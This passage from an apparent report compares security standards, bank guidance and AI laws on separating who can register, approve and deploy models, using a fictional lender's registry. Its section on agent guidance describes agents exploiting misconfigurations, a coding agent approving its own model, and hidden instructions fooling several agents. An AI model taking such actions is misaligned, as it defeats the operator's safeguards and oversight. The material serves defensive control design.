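Two other controls imply separation. Control 8.31 requires separate environments for development, testing and production, and control 8.15 covers producing, protecting and analysing logs. Control 8.31 is awkward to apply to a registry, because training jobs write to it from development and servers read from it in production. If Pellam puts the registry in its development environment, production depends on a system that researchers can reach. If it puts the registry in production, every training job needs write access to production. A third cloud account outside both environments, like the central account in AWS's design,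 avoids both problems.

Companies that follow both NIST and ISO can reuse much of their evidence. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* maps NIST's AC-5 (separation of duties) to one ISO control, 5.3, and AC-6 (least privilege) to five. Pellam could therefore show both auditors the same document on conflicting duties, but would need to gather its evidence on least privilege from several places.

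### Payment card rules

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers organisations that handle payment card data. It would apply to Pellam if borrowers repaid their loans by card, and to loan-reader if the model ran on systems that handled card data or could affect the security of that data. The current version is 4.0.1, and in June 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council began consulting on the next version and invited suggestions about AI.

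The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires access controls that separate production from development and testing environments (clause 6.5.3). Clause 6.5.4 requires companies to separate roles between those environments so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". This is the closest of these rules to Pellam's own policy, and it requires separation outright. The council gives the familiar reason that two people would have to collude to hide an activity.

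The clause makes an exception for companies with few staff, where one person may hold several roles if extra procedures keep that person accountable. The council's example is a developer who administers the development environment and uses a separate, ordinary account in production. The example is narrower than the exception, since an ordinary account probably can't deploy anything. A three-person company that wanted its developer to deploy models too would need stronger procedures, such as having a colleague check the deployment log every day.

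PCI DSS is unusually helpful about evidence because it lists the assessor's tests beside each requirement. An assessor applying them to loan-reader might ask Pellam for the following.

| Assessor's test | What Pellam could produce |
|---|---|
| Read the procedures for changes and for separating roles | The release procedure and the table of who can register, approve and deploy |
| Examine the settings that separate production | Network rules and permissions exported from the development and deployment accounts |
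| Trace recent changes back to their records | For each version that started on a server: the reason for the change, its security impact, the test results, the approval and the plan for undoing it |
| Observe the work and interview staff | A release carried out in front of the assessor, and interviews with the researcher and the reviewer |

For the third test, the assessor should take the list of changes from the deployment log, which shows what the servers actually ran, and look for an approval for each change. This would expose Server C, which was running a model that nobody had approved. An assessor who started with Pellam's approval records would find a matching model for each one and miss Server C.

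The tests for separating roles are weaker than those for separating environments. For environments (6.5.3), the assessor examines access settings, while for roles (6.5.4) the listed tests are reading policies, observing processes and interviewing staff. An assessor who relied mainly on the interviews could confirm that the two environments were separate without noticing that one engineer had a powerful account in each. Pellam can guard against this by offering the assessor a list of everyone with accounts in both.

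### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on the controls a company uses to protect systems and data that its customers depend on. No law requires one, but large customers often refuse to sign a contract without one. Pellam might need one if it offered loan-reader to banks as a service.

In a SOC 2 audit, the accountant applies criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Under criterion CC6.3, companies must consider least privilege and segregation of duties when they grant and remove access. Criterion CC8.1 covers authorising, testing and approving changes. SOC 2 implies separation of duties but doesn't strictly require it, because a company could consider dividing duties and then choose another control.

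Companies also describe their own controls, and the accountant tests those. Pellam could write "a colleague reviews each model before release" or "the servers reject any model without the reviewer's signature". Pellam could receive a favourable opinion with either, though the second control is much harder to get around. A bank that receives the report should therefore read the descriptions and any exceptions the accountant found, as well as the opinion at the front.

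There are two kinds of report. A Type 1 report covers how a company had designed its controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or 12 months. For a Type 2 report covering a year, an accountant might ask Pellam for:

1. a complete list of the year's changes to models in production, with the query that produced it
2. the registration, test results, signed approval and deployment record for each of 25 changes that the accountant picks
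3. a list, on a date the accountant picks, of everyone who could register, approve or deploy a model, including administrators
4. the four quarterly access reviews, and proof that Pellam then removed the rights it had decided to remove
5. the record of each emergency override and of the review that followed it

The sample in the second request can easily miss a rare violation. Suppose Pellam made 250 changes in the year, and two had no approval. A random sample of 25 would miss both about 81% of the time, since (225/250) × (224/249) ≈ 0.81. Pellam's comparison program checks all 250, so the accountant would learn more by testing the program. For example, the accountant could plant an unapproved model on a test server and see whether the program reports it.

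### Change controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and larger companies must also get an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. The section doesn't mention separation of duties, but the Act implies it through the framework most companies use for the assessment. That framework, from a group of accounting bodies known as COSO, calls for managers to separate incompatible duties or find an alternative where that isn't practical.

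Auditors test IT general controls on the systems that supply data for the financial accounts. They check who can change a program, who approved and tested each change, and whether developers can deploy their own work to production. If developers can, auditors look for a compensating control, such as an independent person who reviews every production change afterwards. That reviewer needs a change log that developers can't edit.

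A model matters to these auditors only if it can affect the financial statements. Suppose Pellam were a listed company that had lent $200 million, and it used loan-reader's risk grades to estimate that borrowers wouldn't repay 4% of it. Pellam would set aside $8 million for losses. If someone tampered with the model and lowered the estimate to 3%, Pellam would set aside $6 million instead and report $2 million more profit before tax that year, so the auditor would have good reason to test the registry. If loan-reader only helped staff read applications, the auditor would probably give it much less attention, even though tampering could still harm applicants.

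The consequences can be more serious than a poor SOC 2 report. If a weakness creates a reasonable possibility that a material error will go undetected in the accounts, the company must publicly disclose it as a material weakness. A chief executive who has ignored the reviewer's complaints about shared logins may take the same complaint seriously from an auditor who can report it to investors.

### Bank guidance and independent validation

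For 15 years, the main American guidance on models in banking was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. It recommended that people with no stake in a model's success validate it by checking that it works as intended and identifying its limits. It also advised banks to let only approved people change a model's code and to log every change.

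The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. It still recommends "effective challenge", in which experts with enough independence and standing question a model and get it changed if necessary. But its sections on validation and governance don't repeat SR 11-7's advice about who can alter a model's code. They also base the quality of validation on the rigour of the review, with less emphasis on the reviewers' position in the organisation.

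The agencies also narrowed the scope. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, notes that SR 11-7 addressed banks of any size that the Federal Reserve and OCC supervised. The new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of both.

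Loan-reader is a language model that writes recommendations, so the guidance wouldn't cover it even at a large bank, though it would cover a conventional credit-scoring model at the same bank. The bank's newest and least predictable models may therefore get less scrutiny under this guidance than its older ones, unless the bank extends its own rules to them. The Federal Reserve suggests doing so when it tells banks to use their wider risk management to choose suitable controls.

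The guidance recommends independent validation but doesn't enforce it. The Federal Reserve states that failing to comply won't bring supervisory criticism, while FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" won't. This difference probably matters little, because a footnote in the Federal Reserve's version warns that supervisors may still act on unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

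Independent validation and separated access solve different problems, and a bank can have either without the other. Suppose a validation team tests and approves a model, but the developers can still deploy whatever they like. If one of them retrains the model and puts it into production, the validation report will describe a model that customers no longer use. Pellam could also divide its access rights perfectly but appoint a reviewer who knows nothing about lending, in which case nobody could bypass the review but it would catch very little.

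Pellam's signed approvals already connect the two. A bank could do the same through its model inventory, the list of models that the guidance describes as common practice. An inventory entry may cover many versions of a model, while a registry records each version separately. If the entry included the digest of the last validated version, an auditor could compare it with the digest of the model in use.

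The guidance also allows a bank to use a model in an emergency before anyone has validated it, but the Federal Reserve suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Pellam's emergency override, which is capped at 5% of applications, is one way to limit use.

### Passing an audit with one all-powerful administrator

A common criticism of these rules is that a company can pass an audit while one administrator has, or can get, every right. At Pellam, an auditor who compared the table of rights with the registry's settings would find no conflict, because the table leaves out the cloud administrator, who can grant themselves all three rights. UpGuard's *AC-5*, a security vendor's guide, lists the related mistake of defining separation of duties in a policy but never enforcing it technically.

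An auditor could reply that the rules already cover the administrator. NIST's notes on AC-5 tell organisations to look across all their systems, and its moderate baseline restricts powerful accounts to chosen people and requires regular reviews of those accounts' privileges. Tarleton State University requires each system's owner to keep and review a list of everyone with administrative access. On this view, if an audit missed Pellam's cloud administrator, the fault was in the audit's scope and not in the rule. The auditor could add that somebody has to administer every system, so the realistic aim is to have other people see what the administrator does.

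The reply defends the rules well, but it doesn't help a customer who sees only a certificate and can't tell how much the auditor examined. PCI DSS and NIST also let small organisations use other measures instead of separating duties, so two companies can comply with the same clause even if only one has separated them. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that no single person can release a model.

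A live test would give better evidence. The auditor could ask the researcher to deploy an unapproved version on a test cluster with the same settings as production, and see whether the deployment check rejects it, as it should. The cloud administrator could then try to turn off the check, which should fail without a second person's approval. Both attempts might take half an hour. They would leave entries in the deployment log, so the auditor could see whether anyone at Pellam noticed.

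### The clauses side by side

The last column gives the control Pellam would offer as evidence. The strength applies only to organisations that must follow the rule or have chosen to.

| Clause | Demand | Strength | Pellam's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-5 | Document which duties conflict and set permissions to match | Requires | Separate identities for registering, approving and deploying |
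| NIST AC-6 | Grant only the access each task needs | Implies | Quarterly access reviews |
| NIST CM-5 | Restrict who can make changes | Implies | Deployment check and limited deploy rights |
| NIST AU-6 and AU-9 | Review logs and protect them | Implies | Comparison program and separate log account |
| ISO 27001, 5.3 | Segregate conflicting duties | Requires, unless the company justifies leaving it out | Written list of conflicting duties, with matching permissions |
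| ISO 27001, 8.31 and 8.15 | Separate environments; keep and protect logs | Implies | Separate cloud accounts and write-once logs |
| PCI DSS 6.5.3 | Separate production with access controls | Implies | Separate development and deployment accounts |
| PCI DSS 6.5.4 | Separate roles so that only approved changes go live | Requires, with an exception for small teams | Reviewer's signature on each version |
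| SOC 2, CC6.3 and CC8.1 | Consider segregation when granting access; approve changes | Implies | Signed approvals and deployment records |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | Assess controls over financial reporting | Implies | Independent review of every production change |
| SR 26-2 | Have independent experts challenge models | Recommends validation, not separated access | Reviewer's own tests, tied to a digest |

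## What AI-specific guidance and law require

Companies applying the general rules must work out for themselves that a model registry is an information system. Newer documents address AI directly, and some name model registries. Most are advisory, so a company can ignore them without breaking a law or losing a certificate. Some are certifiable, meaning an outside assessor can check a company against them. The binding laws mainly cover sensitive uses of AI and developers of the most powerful models, so most would not apply to Pellam.

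### NIST's AI overlays

NIST is preparing a series of overlays for AI, each adapting the controls in its SP 800-53 catalogue to one kind of system. It renamed the project on October 20, 2026. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The planned overlays still cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

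Nobody can use NIST's overlays yet. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but in January 2026 it planned the first drafts for the end of June. The project page, as updated in October, still lists only a concept paper and an outline of one overlay. The finished overlays will be advisory, since organisations are "not required to use the provided overlays".

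The outline covers predictive AI, such as a program that scores job applicants. Its advice on AC-6, the least-privilege control, would suit Pellam too. NIST applies the control to people, services, models, pipelines and AI agents. It suggests "unique, non-shared identities" for training pipelines, the services that run models and the agents that monitor them. Each service account should reach only specific datasets, model files and computing resources. A company that followed this advice couldn't run training and deployment under one shared token. It could still let one engineer control the accounts for both, because the advice doesn't cover who controls them.

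The provisional list of controls in NIST's outline omits AC-5, which requires separation of duties. It includes CM-5 (restricting changes), AU-2 and AU-6 (logging events and reviewing the logs) and SR-4 (recording where components came from). NIST assumes that an organisation has already adopted the moderate baseline, which contains AC-5, so the requirement still applies. But the baseline also contains AC-6 (least privilege), CM-5 and AU-6, and NIST lists those anyway, presumably because AI affects how to apply them. AC-5 needs the same treatment. A sentence naming training, approval and deployment as conflicting duties would make the registry much harder to overlook. NIST calls the list incomplete, so it may still add such a sentence.

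The outline is less helpful on theft. NIST suggests that secret copying of data may matter less during training, when ordinary IT measures may prevent it, and focuses its advice on models already in use. This distinction makes little sense for Pellam. The weights of version 13 are the same 14 GB in the storage bucket as on the servers, and one ordinary IT measure, logging reads of the bucket, is off by default on AWS.

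NIST also warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter how a model behaves, and wants companies to analyse their effects. This supports Pellam's decision to put loan-reader's prompts and settings in the signed manifest.

A related document may delay the overlays further. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) announces a new draft catalogue of attacks on AI, with a focus on agents, and invites comments until December 18. The outline links each control to attacks in the 2025 edition, so NIST may have to revise some of those links.

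### Protecting weights before deployment

NIST SP 800-218A, published in final form in July 2024, extends NIST's general advice on secure software to generative AI. In a task it rates as high priority, NIST recommends protecting "all training pipelines, model registries, and other components" through least privilege. It also recommends continuously monitoring changes to models in the registry. The document is advisory, and NIST tells developers to adapt or omit items according to their risks.

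The advice on weights is stricter: "Permit indirect access only to model weights." Staff would query a model through a program that returns its outputs without giving them access to the weight files. NIST also lists preventing all human access to weights as a consideration for developers, which is weaker than a recommendation.

At Pellam, indirect access would end unexplained downloads like the researcher's at 21:48, because the researcher could compare versions by querying them. The reviewer is a harder case, because the review depends on testing the exact files. If a service ran the tests, one fewer person could steal the model, but the reviewer would have to trust whoever ran the service to test the right files. Pellam could run the service in an account that neither the researcher nor the release pipeline can change, but it would then have another administrator to monitor.

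NIST mentions multi-party authorization (approval by more than one person) only as one of several extra protections for weights, which also include encryption, signatures and computers with no network connection. A developer could therefore choose encryption without appointing a second approver.

SP 800-218A also excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems from its scope. It supports Pellam's limits on who can change the registry, but gives no advice on who can release a registered model to customers.

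### Joint government guidance on deployment

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from five countries, is also advisory. It is written for organisations that run models developed by someone else, especially in high-threat settings. As an example of good practice, it suggests limiting access to weights to "a set of privileged users with two-person control".

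Two-person control protects model weights better against theft than against tampering. The US government usually defines it as requiring two authorised people, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. A colleague watching an engineer copy a file can meet that standard, but a reviewer approving new weights can't fully meet it, because nobody can recognise a backdoor by looking at the file.

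Two people also can't be present every time a server loads loan-reader, because the cluster may start a server at any hour. Pellam could apply the two-person rule to people who want access to the files and to changes in the list of software that may read them. Servers running the listed software could then load the model unattended.

The agencies also recommend isolated storage for weights, tamper-proof copies of each release and logs that nobody can change. They advise that the person responsible for the security of AI systems should also be responsible for the organisation's security in general. This is compatible with separation of duties if that person is accountable for the controls but can't personally register, approve or deploy a model.

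Later guidance covers the supply chain. NSA (2025), joint advice released in May, covers securing the data that trains and operates AI. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, comes closest to describing Pellam's registry. It recommends keeping a registry of model versions that an organisation has "verified, tested, and approved for use". It doesn't specify who may approve a version or edit the registry, so a company could follow the advice while letting one person do both.

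They also recommend reproducible builds, in which a publisher releases a model's components and instructions so that users can rebuild the model and compare checksums. This is more practical for compressing a large language model than for training one, since training runs are hard to repeat exactly.

### Guidance on AI agents

Governments have been more explicit about separation of duties for AI agents than for models. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises developers to "codify separation of duties" by giving agents distinct roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". It also recommends that each agent have its own keys and that no agent be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs. Pellam's rules for its coding and operations agents are close to this advice.

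The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. But if the agents run on the same language model, one hidden instruction may fool them all, so Pellam should treat every release of loan-reader as high-stakes. The guidance sensibly lets the system's designers or operators, not the agents, decide which actions need a person's approval.

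Another recommendation is to keep a list of authorised agents and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. Pellam's comparison program could do this with little extra work, and would find an unauthorised agent much as it found the unapproved model on server C.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It recommends giving each agent only the access its task needs and paying particular attention to "channels for creating copies of SI model weights". The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. If agents do this, a small gap in permissions, such as a bucket that the training job can write to after approval, is urgent even if no outsider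 knows about it.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. They treat an action as instructed if it results from an attacker's hidden text or a deliberately planted backdoor. If Pellam's coding agent found a way to approve its own model, Pellam would need to know what the agent had read beforehand to decide whether this was a control incident. Pellam's log should therefore keep the agent's inputs as well as its actions.

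### Standards that assessors can check

A customer can't ask Pellam for a certificate showing that it follows a security agency's advice. Standards are more useful for this, but the main AI standards contain little about separating duties.

| Standard | Relevant demand | Separation of duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Separate development environments, with least privilege | Implied | Voluntary, but written as requirements that an assessor can check |
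| ISO/IEC 42001 | Defined roles for AI, a deployment plan and event logs | Implied at most | Certifiable |
| AI Controls Matrix | Separated duties and least privilege in granting access | Named | Certifiable through the publisher's own scheme |

ETSI, a European standards body, based its standard on a voluntary British code of practice. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers readers to the NSA's 2024 deployment guidance, so the advisory documents also influence the standards. ETSI's requirement for separate environments would help keep Pellam's researcher away from the production servers, but it wouldn't stop Pellam from giving one engineer an account in each environment.

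ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001, and auditors use it to certify a company's system for managing AI. The company chooses when to log events, but must log them at least while the AI system is in use. So Pellam could log loan-reader's answers, keep no record of who changed the registry, and still earn the certificate. A customer who cares about access would learn more from an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers the registry, because that standard has a control for separating conflicting duties.

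The AI Controls Matrix, from an industry group called the Cloud Security Alliance, contains 243 controls. It includes separation of duties because it builds on the alliance's older list for cloud services. That control is general, so Pellam would still have to specify that registering, approving and deploying a model are conflicting duties.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, and its strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses like credit assessment, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

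If Pellam lent in the EU, its obligations would depend on its borrowers. The creditworthiness category covers natural persons, so it wouldn't include a loan to a limited company but probably would include one to a self-employed baker. Since loan-reader would read both kinds of application, Pellam would do best to plan for the stricter obligations.

A high-risk system must automatically record events while it operates, and companies must keep those logs for at least six months, much less than the period Pellam chose. The logging requirement applies to the running system, so a log of loan-reader's activity might satisfy it even if nothing records who moved an alias in the registry.

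The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures against data and model poisoning, where appropriate, and to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. That phrase fits an outsider with stolen credentials better than a researcher who misuses valid ones. A regulator might still argue that the Act's broader requirement for appropriate cybersecurity covers insiders.

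The Act requires confirmation by two people in one situation. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features before anyone acts on it. The Act doesn't require a second person to approve a new version of a model, even if the model is behind thousands of such decisions.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate binding duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can meet it. Signatories agree to defend against insiders as well as outsiders, track every device and location that holds unreleased weights, limit and regularly check who can access those weights, and vet the people who can. They may use other measures that achieve the same aims. These are the EU's most detailed rules on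 who may read a model's files, but they don't apply to a company like Pellam that only lightly fine-tunes someone else's model.

### US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". This covers tampering and theft, including by employees. But the developer chooses its own controls, so the law doesn't require a second approver.

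The law restricts developers more once they make a specific promise. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer follows its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promised in its framework that two people approve every release, but one engineer could release a model alone, California could penalise the developer for a weakness that would have been lawful without that promise. This may encourage developers to write vague frameworks.

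New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Audits should show whether developers keep their promises, but they have the same limit as a SOC 2 report if the auditor tests only the controls the developer chose to describe.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It also defines five security levels by the attacker each should be able to stop. These levels offer a way to compare how well developers protect their weights.

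| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations |

Level 3 is the first to cover insider threats, so a company aiming for level 2 isn't planning to defend against its own employees. Nevo and colleagues recommend that companies aiming for the higher levels keep copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access. At the time, they thought reaching level 5 would require years of work and help from governments.

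The levels are advisory and concern theft. A company could prevent all employees from copying a model and still let one engineer deploy an unreviewed version. Pellam would need a second scale for tampering, based on the smallest group that could deploy an unreviewed model.

### What the leading developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published commitments on security, but in different forms.

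Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls for its most capable models, including a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Such limits work best for large models. At an illustrative 1 GB an hour, a thief would need about 83 days to copy a model of 2,000 GB, but only 14 hours to copy loan-reader. The two-person rule also makes theft harder for sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic's policy at the time didn't require these controls to stop them.

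OpenAI reported in June 2024 that employees on its research systems needed approval from more than one person to reach storage containing model weights, and that this access expired after a set time. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI added a required review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff and then to release. This review comes closer to separating the registry from deployment than a limit on copying does, because it controls what happens to a finished model. It also addresses the risk that staff could misuse a model, or be harmed by it, before any customer sees it.

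Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends higher RAND security levels for models with more dangerous abilities, with some of the highest for models that could automate AI research. A RAND level is easier to compare across companies than a list of controls, but an outsider can't tell from it whether one Google engineer could deploy a model alone.

These are the companies' own accounts, and they don't prove that the controls work. xAI also had a review process for Grok's prompt, and someone bypassed it.

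An outside evaluator could run the same kind of live test as Pellam's auditor and also try to copy decoy weights, first from an ordinary engineer's account and then from an administrator's.
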